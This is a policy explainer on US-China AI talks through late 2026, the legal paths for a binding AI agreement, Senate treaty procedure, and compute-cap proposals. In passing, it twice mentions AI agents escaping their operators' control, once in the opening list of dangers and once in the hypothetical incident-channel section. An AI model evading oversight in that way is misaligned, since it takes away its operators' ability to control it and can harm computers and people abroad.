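# Why a formal US-China AI agreement would be hard to ratify, and what could keep the peace meanwhile

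## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in both countries use very large numbers of specialised chips to train the most advanced systems, which can write software, do scientific work and carry out long online tasks with little supervision. The two governments compete for the lead, but they also face some of the same dangers. The Straits Times, in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, lists attacks on infrastructure, help for people who want to build biological weapons, and AI agents (programs that act online on their own) escaping their operators' control. American and Chinese officials have discussed such risks on and off since May 2024, and their presidents have announced several understandings. As of early December 2026, none of these is a treaty or creates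 an obligation under international law.

A *formal agreement* binds both states under international law. It can be called a "treaty", a "protocol" or a "memorandum", as long as both governments intended it to be binding. An *informal arrangement*, such as an understanding, a statement, a telephone line or a practice of matching each other's restraint, creates no such obligation. A government can drop it without breaking the law, though it may lose trust by doing so.

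Formal agreements usually take effect in three steps. At *signature*, representatives of both governments sign the final text. For important agreements, this seldom binds either state to the terms, but it fixes the wording and signals that both intend to proceed. At *ratification*, each state consents to be bound, after whatever approval its own law requires. (In the United States, the Senate approves treaties and the president ratifies them, though Americans often speak of the Senate ratifying them.) At *entry into force*, the agreement becomes binding, often on the day the two sides exchange their ratifications. Months or years can pass between signature and entry into force, and AI companies will keep developing their technology in the meantime.

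Until a binding agreement is in force, the aim would be *near-term stability*, meaning that neither side has strong reason to rush, to strike, or to misread an AI incident as an attack. The two governments have recently begun to speak of "strategic stability", but they mean their relationship as a whole.

### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had promised such talks when they met in California the previous November. The delegations issued no joint statement. In separate accounts of the meeting, the White House complained about Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese foreign ministry complained about American restrictions on China's AI sector. Neither account contained binding commitments, and the two governments held no second round while Biden was in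 office.

The next step was narrower but more definite. Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House's account of the meeting, affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement and created no legal duty. It covered only the decision to fire, and left open what AI might do in the warning and intelligence systems on which a president would base that decision. The two leaders also announced no way for either side to check the other. Still, the statement was specific and one of the governments had put it in writing, which is not true of some of what came later.

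Under Donald Trump, AI returned to the US-China agenda through the trade talks. When Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but they set no limits on what either country builds. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired a first round in the United States in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. The Chinese commerce ministry also called it the first, so it evidently does not count Geneva as part of the same series. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the exchange within that month's consultations on economic and trade issues.

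Bessent and He also negotiate tariffs, and UDN reports that officials prepared the next round under the trade consultations as well. Using the trade channel gives the AI dialogue an established process and senior chairs, which the Geneva talks lacked. But a dispute over chips or rare earths could delay talks about AI systems that escape human control.

### Washington, September 2026

Xi came to Washington a few days later. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, point out in *Before the first AI crisis*. The two governments instead published two short passages, one each. The White House put its version in a fact sheet, a list of outcomes that it issued on its own authority late on Friday 25 September. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a version on the Saturday.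 A ChinaTechNews article, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes both, and they differ in these places:

| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
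| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Otherwise the sentences are so similar that officials very probably worked on them together. In both, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the two governments agree to set up an *incident channel*, a line for telling each other about a dangerous AI event.

The American and Chinese texts differ on what to call AI. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. Trump's administration uses the term instead of AI because he dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks means fake, as he told reporters in remarks that CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes. The wording is harmless in a press release but could cause problems in a binding agreement, because researchers have long used "superintelligence"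 to mean a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. A lawyer who read "SI incidents" in that sense could argue that the channel covers no system in use today. Negotiators of a formal text would have to write a definition, which the two governments could put off in September because nothing depended on it.

They put off other decisions too. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear what kind of incident would warrant using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel itself was still a plan in mid-November, on the eve of the next summit, when The Straits Times described it as an idea that Trump and Xi would try to advance.

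Neither statement is binding. The two governments signed no joint document, so if they disagree about what they settled in Washington, each can point only to its own press release. On the day Xi flew home, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not open American AI to China while America was ahead. The Chinese foreign ministry sounded warmer. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was ready to keep up exchanges with Washington through the intergovernmental dialogue. In the same answer, he called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

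According to the Chinese readout, the two sides also agreed in Washington to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication between their armed forces, though this is not specifically about AI. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and that naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. At the start of December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) cited a November report by the South China Morning Post that the two militaries were still working on the memorandum and that officials within the American administration held differing views.

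### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In its readout, China promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for what the two governments call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, there was no major breakthrough.

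A day later, back from China, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an understanding on AI in war. His words, quoted in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters dispatch, are the only account of it. At one point he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". At another he said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

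The two formulas set different rules. If a drone picked out and destroyed a single vehicle with no person in the loop, it would break the understanding under the first formula, but not under the second unless one strike counts as a major operation. The second formula also covers only the launch, so a general who approved an offensive could perhaps leave the rest of it to machines. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article from Centrum.cz, raises the same question of whether approving the whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm every attack. The American administration has not answered that question.

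China has not confirmed even the loose version. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", which refers to AI in general. According to Centrum.cz, the foreign ministry's readout doesn't mention specific limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding.

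So the evidence for a military understanding is one interview with Bessent, who does not run the armed forces, about a conversation that the other party has described in vaguer terms. His account is still credible, because Xi's sentence is consistent with it and the two governments had already made some progress toward such an understanding in 2024. But unlike the narrow, written statement made under Biden, Trump's understanding is broad and nobody has written it down. If a dispute arose next year over an autonomous weapon, neither government could produce a Shenzhen text to show that the other had broken its word.

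### The November round and the Miami summit

Under both Washington texts, another round of the AI dialogue was due no later than November. In a 10 November speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

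Chinese commentary was more demanding. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social-media account with ties to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiators and set out three subjects for November in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The account is a fair guide to official thinking, but its posts are not official positions. The first subject was a common scale of AI risks, since the two sides could hardly coordinate without agreeing on which risks are major. The second was rules for reporting incidents, covering which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and with what consequence for a government that fails to report. The third was a place for AI governance in the wider exchanges between the two countries, with more states taking part. The reporting rules go beyond the exchange of information on Bessent's list, and their deadlines and consequences begin to look like the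 substance of an agreement.

UDN gave the date of the round as 27 November. Three days before that, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should take up next, still gave only November as the meeting date. Whether the delegations met on the 27th remains unconfirmed. If they did not, the reason may only be a crowded calendar, and UDN describes the original promise as a meeting within the fourth quarter, which would leave December. But the only dated commitment in either Washington text would already have slipped.

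Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, their fourth meeting of the year, at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies at Trump's golf club near Miami. It is not clear whether AI is on the agenda. AI safety could come up in talks about chips and trade, but those issues are more pressing and could crowd it out. The American commerce department tightened its controls on advanced chips on 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. The trade truce runs out in January. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted in The Straits Times, thought that Xi's team would need to "negotiate night and day" before Miami to stop further export controls.

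### What a formal agreement would add

Neither Biden nor Trump has put any of these steps before the Senate, and neither had to. A president can hold talks, issue a fact sheet or share his views on drones with another leader without anyone's consent. The two leaders can also reach understandings without a treaty. Before Shenzhen, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

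First, a formal agreement would have created a legal obligation. A state that breaks one has wronged the other party, and changing its mind is no excuse. No court is likely to force a great power to keep its commitments on AI, but lawyers on both sides would have insisted on defining terms like "major military operation" and "incident" in advance, because their governments would have been bound by them.

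Neither government has explained how anyone would verify compliance with the Shenzhen understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Promises to talk need little monitoring, but limits on training or weapons do need it, because a government that suspects the other of cheating has a strong incentive to cheat first. Verification is also where Trump's stated views create the most difficulty, since inspection means letting the other side see something and he has said that he is "not looking to open it up".

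Finally, a formal agreement would last longer. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". He meant it as a compliment, but the present arrangements do depend on the two men staying in office. Trump has two years left. His successor will inherit two press releases and the recollection of a conversation, and will be free to ignore them. A formal agreement would still bind the United States after Trump leaves, until a later government deliberately and publicly withdrew.

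## Does an AI agreement have to go to the Senate as a treaty?

An AI agreement doesn't necessarily have to go to the Senate as a treaty. A president has four legal ways to reach an understanding with another government, and only one requires approval from two-thirds of the senators present. The options for an AI agreement depend on what it would oblige people to do. The president can promise on his own authority that American officials will answer calls from their Chinese counterparts, but he can't order a company to stop training a model unless Congress has given him that power, whatever the agreement is called.

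### The four routes

| Route | Source of authority | Who must approve | Binding under international law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The treaty clause of the Constitution | Two-thirds of the senators present; the president then ratifies | Yes |
| Congressional-executive agreement | An act of Congress, passed before or after the negotiation | Majorities in both houses | Yes |
| Sole executive agreement | The president's own constitutional powers | The president | Yes |
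| Non-binding instrument | The president's general conduct of foreign relations | The president, or officials acting for him | No |

All three binding routes would give China the same legal claim on the United States, but they differ in their domestic effect. The Office of Legal Counsel (1996), which writes legal opinions for the executive branch, says a treaty creates obligations between states and, if it is "self-executing", also supplies a rule that American courts apply directly. A treaty that isn't self-executing binds nobody inside the country until Congress passes an ordinary statute to carry it out. Lawyers also generally agree that a treaty cannot spend money or create a federal crime by itself. An AI treaty with duties for private companies would therefore need two-thirds of the Senate, and then a majority in both houses to pass the statute.

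A congressional-executive agreement needs only one statute, which both approves the agreement and implements it. The practice is nearly as old as the Constitution. Congress authorised the president to borrow abroad in 1790, and two years later it let the Postmaster General make arrangements with foreign post offices. The Office of Legal Counsel called the constitutionality of such agreements "firmly established" and cited Supreme Court decisions from 1892 and 1928. But those two cases were about tariffs, and the office is the executive branch's own lawyer, so its opinion is weaker evidence about arms control than a court ruling would be. The courts may never rule on the question, however. In 2001 a federal appeals court declined to decide whether the North American Free Trade Agreement should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, as its opponents argued, because the court thought the question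 belonged to the political branches.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department recognises three sources of authority for executive agreements, alone or in combination: existing treaties, statutes and the president's powers under Article II. In its published reports through October 2025, the department cited statutes most often and existing treaties least. Some of those statutes don't mention international agreements. For one agreement with Canada, the department relied partly on a law that appropriated money for a flood-control project in the Columbia River Basin. A president who wanted a binding agreement on AI testing could similarly try to rely on whatever law funds the government's own testing.

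Non-binding instruments are the easiest to make. In a 2025 submission to the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, the American government valued them because they allow political commitments "with minimal procedural or other requirements". The Washington fact sheet and the Shenzhen understanding are examples. The president only has to report some of the important commitments of this kind to Congress.

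Presidents now submit only a small share of international agreements to the Senate as treaties. Researchers working for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee counted 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989, so treaties made up less than 6 per cent of the total. The executive agreements include those that Congress authorised as well as those the president made alone. The count is old, but treaties have not become more common since, and recent presidents have sent the Senate only a handful in a typical year.

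State Department officials choose among the routes under the *Circular 175 procedure*, named after a 1955 departmental instruction. The department's Foreign Affairs Manual lists eight factors for them to weigh: how far the agreement commits the whole nation or exposes it to risk; whether it is meant to affect state laws; whether it can take effect without new legislation; how the United States has handled similar agreements; what form Congress prefers; how formal the agreement should be; how long it will last and how quickly the government needs it; and what other countries usually do. The manual doesn't rank these factors, so officials have room for judgement. An agreement to limit AI development would bring large national risks and require new legislation, which are both reasons to involve Congress, but the pace of the technology would be a reason to choose the quickest route.

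### The arms control statute

Congress has narrowed the president's choice for agreements that limit weapons. A provision first enacted in 1961, now section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, bars officials from using any existing act of Congress to obligate the country to cut or cap its armed forces or armaments in a "militarily significant manner". To do that, the president must use the treaty power or Congress must authorise the action through "further affirmative legislation".

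Several words in the provision matter for AI. It covers only actions that would "obligate" the United States, so a president could promise matching restraint in a speech without breaking the statute. Congress added "militarily significant" in 1994; before that, the bar covered any limit on armaments, however small. Congress also replaced "any other law" with "any other Act" that year, which arguably helps a president who claims to act on his constitutional powers alone. That would be a bold claim, because the provision is evidently meant to stop a president from limiting American weapons by himself.

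The legislative exception worked for the 1972 Interim Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Richard Nixon signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972 together with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He sent the treaty to the Senate. The Interim Agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, went to both houses for approval by joint resolution, a measure that passes like a bill and becomes law when the president signs it. Nixon signed the resolution on 30 September, and the agreement entered into force on 3 October, a little over four months after he signed it in Moscow. This route avoided the two-thirds rule, but Congress still added its view that a later treaty should not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

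The Office of Legal Counsel relied on a 1990 study that identified three congressional-executive agreements of a political-military kind since 1970. Only SALT I limited American weapons. The other two, the Sinai agreements of 1975 and 1981, set up American participation in an early-warning system and a peacekeeping force. The Senate has tried to prevent another agreement like SALT I. When it consented to New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty with Russia, it declared that further militarily significant reductions could be made only through the treaty power. The declaration doesn't amend the statute, but a president can expect senators to resist a second attempt. Bill Clinton had already learned to expect this resistance. The Office of Legal Counsel advised in November 1996 that Congress could authorise changes to an arms control treaty by statute, but the following year he sent the Senate a change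 to the limits on conventional forces in Europe, which it approved as a treaty.

SALT I was also simpler than an AI limit would be. It restricted missiles that belonged to the two governments, and each side counted the other's launchers by satellite. Congress only had to approve the text, without regulating an industry or arranging for Soviet inspectors to enter private buildings.

### Are models, chips and data centres armaments?

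Section 2573 does not define "armaments". The word clearly covers missiles. It also fits an AI system that the Defense Department uses to pick targets or break into enemy networks, since such a system functions as a weapon. It is harder to apply to a commercial model that writes software for banks, even if an officer could use the same model to plan an attack. It is harder still to apply to chips, which are components with mostly civilian uses. The statute also refers to the armaments "of the United States", but private companies own most of the large American data centres.

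A nearby section of the U.S. Code supports the narrower reading. Section 2576, which covers government programmes that may affect arms control, lists "armaments, ammunition, implements of war, or military facilities" in one paragraph and "technology with potential military application" in another. Congress would hardly have needed both if it had thought that every militarily useful technology was an armament. But the second paragraph also mentions "weapons systems", which are surely armaments. This weakens the argument, because it shows Congress did not separate its terms very carefully.

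A general limit could still fall under the statute because of its effect on the armed forces. If an agreement forbade anyone in either country to train a model above a certain size, the Pentagon couldn't train one or buy one from a contractor. If the most capable models matter in war, and both governments act as if they do, the agreement would limit American forces in a militarily significant way, even if no chip counts as an armament. Negotiators could exempt military systems to avoid this, but then neither side would gain much assurance, because the other could move the forbidden work to a military site.

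Whether the agreement must be a treaty may matter less for a limit on training, because such a limit needs legislation to bind companies anyway. The arms control statute accepts "further affirmative legislation" in place of a treaty, so one act of Congress could approve the agreement, regulate the companies and satisfy section 2573(b). The act would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, while a treaty needs 67 if every senator is present.

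### An incident channel

A binding version of the channel that the two governments announced in September would require each to tell the other within a day of learning that an AI system had escaped its operators' control and was attacking computers abroad. The president could make this as a sole executive agreement, because he directs American diplomacy, controls classified information, and can assign existing staff to a duty desk. There is also precedent, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 by a memorandum of understanding, without a Senate vote. The channel doesn't limit forces or weapons, so the arms control statute doesn't apply.

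The difficulty is that private companies run the systems most likely to cause such an incident and will usually know about it before the government does. A company may prefer to investigate quietly, especially if it fears lawsuits. The president can ask it to report promptly, but he needs a statute to compel it. Without one, American negotiators could promise only that the government will pass on what it knows, and China could reasonably ask how much that is. Congress would also have to provide money if the channel cost more than existing budgets can cover, as a permanent technical centre might.

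### Notification and common safety tests

A more ambitious agreement would have each government notify the other before a developer on its territory releases a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Both would run the same tests, perhaps to check whether a model can help with biological weapons or break into protected networks. Officials can prepare this without a binding text. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for risks from rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures.

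The president could also sign a binding agreement if testing stayed voluntary. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models with their developers' consent, and the president could promise to keep such a centre running and to exchange methods with its Chinese counterpart. But any developer could refuse to take part, and one in a hurry to release a model would have a reason to refuse.

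Existing law may allow the president to require AI companies to report some information. In October 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that Congress must periodically renew, to require reports from companies that trained very large models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later president could revive it and use the reports to notify Beijing, but the next president could cancel the order and leave the United States in breach of its agreement with China.

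Passing the information on to China raises a separate problem, because federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority, and test results may reveal how a model works. For a compulsory scheme, Congress would therefore need to specify which models companies must submit, what the government may tell China, and who pays the testers. It could follow its approach to civilian nuclear cooperation, where a statute sets the conditions and the president negotiates agreements with individual countries within them, then submits each one to Congress for review. Neither notification nor testing limits armaments, so a congressional-executive agreement would be enough. If failing a test barred a model from military use as well, the arms control statute could apply.

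### A verified cap on training compute

Two detailed proposals show what a cap would involve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence with current methods, published its draft in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs, and set two thresholds:

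- above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, nobody may train a new model;
- between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, developers need approval and the authorities monitor the training;
- below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers need neither.

The ban would affect companies immediately. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120B, which is free to download, with about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using existing models, but companies in both countries would have to stop training new ones with that much compute.

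To check compliance, the governments would locate the chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (together about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access there. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, since a more efficient method can produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute.

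The other proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published in July 2026 and calls "Plan A". It presents its recommendation as a story in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Training continues under a limit that both countries raise together. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains how the plan works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments allow factories to ship AI chips only to licensed customers, trace the chips already sold, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", that the other side may audit. The project's forecasters estimate that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

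A president could negotiate either text, but almost nothing in it would take effect when he signed it. A cap would govern what American companies do with their own chips at home, and export controls only cover chips that leave the country. Congress would have to forbid training above the cap, set penalties, create a licensing authority and require owners to declare their chips. It would also have to decide whether to compensate owners, because a company that had to give up a data centre would probably sue for the taking of its property. The inspection system would need a statute too, because section 2574 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of State plan inspection and control systems but put them into effect only "as authorized by law".

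The closest American model for the inspections is the 1998 act that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Congress passed about eighteen months after the Senate approved the convention. Under the act, the government first asks the owner of a site for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must obtain an administrative warrant by showing that the inspection fits the agreed scheme. A *challenge inspection* is one that another member state requests because it suspects cheating. If the owner refuses one of these, the government needs a criminal search warrant, so it must persuade a judge that there is probable cause. The president may refuse any inspection that he believes would threaten national security.

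Routine rules of this kind would suit the large, declared data centres in both proposals, whose owners would mostly have agreed to inspections when they took a licence. Undeclared sites would be harder to inspect. If Chinese intelligence noticed unusual power consumption at a warehouse in Texas and asked for a challenge inspection, the Justice Department would have to persuade an American judge that somebody inside was probably committing a crime, and Beijing might not let it show the evidence. There would first have to be a law making it a crime to have too many chips. With a limit as low as 16 H100s, the owner might be a university laboratory or a small company.

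The chemical weapons rules also do not provide for continuous access, since a warrant normally ends after the search. Congress could make permanent monitoring a condition of owning large numbers of chips. The Supreme Court has allowed inspections without warrants in a few closely regulated trades, including gun dealing and mining, and the government would argue that AI training is one of them. An Article II treaty would not avoid these constitutional limits, because the Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements cannot override constitutional rights. Companies and scientists could also challenge restrictions on publishing research as limits on free speech, even if the restrictions were part of a treaty.

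Customers might have their own claim. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A's monitoring equipment would make it technically trivial for a government to read what people ask their AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, has said that data centres serving ordinary users would face no more surveillance than they do today. Congress could write that limit into the implementing law and require a warrant for users' data, which would make a court more likely to uphold the scheme.

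### Domestic approval in the two proposals

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They have drafted a full text that governments could adopt quickly if that changes, along with a staged path toward it and a list of steps that different actors could take now. This preparation is sensible because a crisis may leave little time for drafting. But the 60 or 67 senators would still have to accept a ban on training even models no larger than those companies were giving away in 2025.

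In Plan A, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner makes a deal with China. Congress plays a small part. On Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo described the scenario's earlier legislation, such as an "AI Transparency Act of 2027", as incremental reform that doesn't seriously change the picture. Leaders make later decisions too. In a scene set in 2031, American regulators want to ban a new Chinese training method. The president telephones Xi, and after an argument the two agree to prohibit it and leave the details to their regulators. An American regulator could enforce that agreement only if Congress had already delegated the power to ban training methods. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before agencies decide questions of great economic importance, so a vaguely worded delegation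 might not be enough.

Friedman's central complaint about the American half of the plan, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that an alarmed president rapidly compels laboratories, reorganises data centres and accepts reciprocal inspections, even though private companies own the facilities, Congress controls laws and money, courts decide property and constitutional claims, and formal treaties need the Senate. He also notes that the scenario's own authors put its chance of happening at between 3 and 15 per cent. The project's defence is that it meant to recommend a good outcome. Axios' *First look* reported that the authors knew they faced a gridlocked Congress, and Kokotajlo told the outlet that it was still worth recommending "what would actually be good".

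That is a fair reason to publish the scenario, but it doesn't answer Friedman's objection, which is about the steps between the president's decision and a company's obedience. One reader, commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement, suggested that a government that believed in superintelligence would take over the companies. Government ownership would remove the need for a company's consent to inspections and make the models look much more like armaments "of the United States". But a takeover would need Congress too. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the steel mills during the Korean War because no law had authorised him to.

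Kokotajlo has since conceded part of the point, telling Lawfare that he might regret a scenario in which nothing important happens before the China deal. He said serious domestic regulation should probably come first, since it would be easier to pass and would make the deal more likely. Friedman also recommends starting with narrow obligations and with domestic laws that can survive a change of leadership. Regulating at home first has a legal advantage too. If Congress had already required American developers to report incidents, submit models for testing and license large clusters of chips, the president could offer China much of that by executive agreement, and would need to return to Congress only for the cap and the foreign inspectors.

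## How does the Senate handle a treaty, and how long does it take?

Most treaties pass through the Senate easily. On 21 October 1998, in the last minutes of a Congress, senators approved 30 of them in a single standing vote. A controversial treaty can take years, and its opponents can often stop it without winning a vote, by keeping it in committee or off the floor.

### From the White House to the committee

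The president begins by sending the Senate the treaty with a letter asking for its consent. He has no deadline for doing this. His officials need time to write a detailed analysis, and he can wait for a friendlier Senate or decide never to submit the treaty.

When a treaty arrives, the Senate has to lift an old rule that keeps it secret. It usually does this by *unanimous consent*, meaning that no senator objects. Senators also use unanimous consent to skip much of their procedure, so one determined opponent can slow most things down. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) describes how Mike Gravel of Alaska held up a tax treaty with Israel in 1980 by objecting to the lifting of secrecy. The full Senate can overrule such an objection by passing a resolution.

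The treaty then goes to the Foreign Relations Committee, the only committee that can report a treaty to the Senate. Other committees may also hold hearings, and for an AI treaty Armed Services, Intelligence, Commerce and Judiciary would probably all want to. The Foreign Relations chairman normally decides whether that committee holds hearings and when it votes, so a chairman who dislikes a treaty can stall it. If the committee votes, a majority can send the treaty to the full Senate with a favourable recommendation, an unfavourable one or none. The committee also drafts the resolution of ratification, the text the Senate votes on.

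The Senate can take a treaty away from the committee by majority vote. But opponents can debate that motion at length, so the leaders would need either 60 votes to end the debate or a deal with the chairman.

Unlike a bill, a treaty doesn't die when a Congress ends after two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a treaty still in committee stays there, and one that the committee has reported but the Senate hasn't finished with goes back to the committee, which must report it again. If the committee had reported an AI treaty in the autumn of 2026 and the Senate had not voted by the end of the Congress, supporters would have to start again in committee in January. The Genocide Convention went to the committee in 1949 and was reported favourably five times before the Senate approved it in 1986.

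### On the Senate floor

A reported treaty goes on the Executive Calendar, the Senate's list of treaties and nominations ready for a vote, and must wait there a day. The majority leader can then move to take it up. If he words the motion correctly, opponents can't debate it, and it needs only a simple majority to pass. In practice the leader decides whether the treaty gets a vote, because a contested treaty may take up a week or more of Senate time that he could use for other business.

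Senators first consider the treaty's text and can vote to change it. They take up the resolution of ratification at least a day later. For most treaties they agree unanimously to go straight to the resolution, but an opponent can insist on the full procedure, in which a clerk reads the whole treaty aloud.

Debate has no time limit unless the Senate votes for *cloture*, which takes three-fifths of all sitting senators, or 60 if there are no vacancies. After cloture, senators can debate for up to 30 more hours, and each can speak for no more than one hour. In September 1992, with adjournment close, Senate leaders feared a filibuster of START I, a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union, so they called a cloture vote and won 87 to 6.

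If the resolution of ratification falls short of two-thirds, the treaty returns to the calendar and, at the end of the Congress, to the committee. A majority can instead vote to send it back to the president. If the resolution passes, the president can still refuse to ratify the treaty. He can also announce before the vote that he won't ratify it, which would make the Senate's work pointless. This matters when a treaty is still pending after the president who signed it has left office.

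### How a majority can change the deal

Senators seldom just vote yes or no on a major treaty. They attach conditions to their consent, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) distinguishes these kinds:

- A *reservation* changes what the United States must do, without changing the text. When the Senate approved a treaty restricting incendiary weapons, it reserved the right to use them where that would reduce civilian casualties.
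- An *understanding* states how the United States reads a term. In a treaty on nuclear terrorism, the Senate added that "armed conflict" does not include riots.
- A *declaration* gives the Senate's opinion on a matter of policy, or states whether American courts may apply the treaty directly.
- Other *conditions*, sometimes called provisos, usually tell the president to do something, such as certify a fact, write a report or consult a committee.

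The Senate can also amend a treaty's text. The president then cannot ratify the treaty until he has reopened negotiations and the other government has accepted the new wording.

All of these need only a simple majority. The two-thirds rule applies only to the final vote and to a motion to postpone the treaty indefinitely. A majority can even replace the whole resolution of ratification with another, according to the precedents in *Treaties*, a chapter of the U.S. Senate's procedural manual. The Senate consents only on the terms in the resolution, so the president must accept them or give up the treaty.

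China would also have a say. In a two-country treaty, a Senate reservation letting American military laboratories train models above the agreed cap would be a counter-offer, and Beijing could accept it, demand the same exemption or abandon the treaty. Calling the exemption an "understanding" wouldn't change that, because a government may judge a condition by its content rather than its label.

Such changes don't always wreck a treaty. When senators objected to the Panama Canal treaties, Jimmy Carter and Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, issued a joint statement clarifying American rights, and in 1978 the Senate amended one of the treaties to include the statement. But Panama had a strong reason to accept the change, because it was getting the canal.

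In theory, 67 senators who support a treaty can defeat any hostile condition, because they are also a majority. But a condition can still pass if it appeals to some of them. A senator who favours an AI treaty may find it hard to vote against requiring China to open its military data centres first.

One standard condition would be especially awkward for an AI treaty. In 1988, after the Reagan administration claimed a new, looser reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Senate attached what became known as the *Byrd-Biden condition* to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It requires the president to keep to the meaning he and the Senate shared when the Senate consented, based on the text and on what his officials told senators. He may adopt a different reading only with the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol, or by statute. The Senate repeated the condition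 in its major arms control resolutions of the following decade and declared that it applied to all treaties. If an AI treaty capped "training" and developers then found a way to make models much more capable after training, American and Chinese officials could not simply agree to read the word more broadly.

### Counting to two-thirds

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, so the yes votes must be at least double the no votes. If all 100 senators vote, 67 must vote yes, and 34 can block the treaty.

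| Senators voting | Yes votes needed | No votes that block |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 34 |
| 97 | 65 | 33 |
| 90 | 60 | 31 |
| 81 | 54 | 28 |
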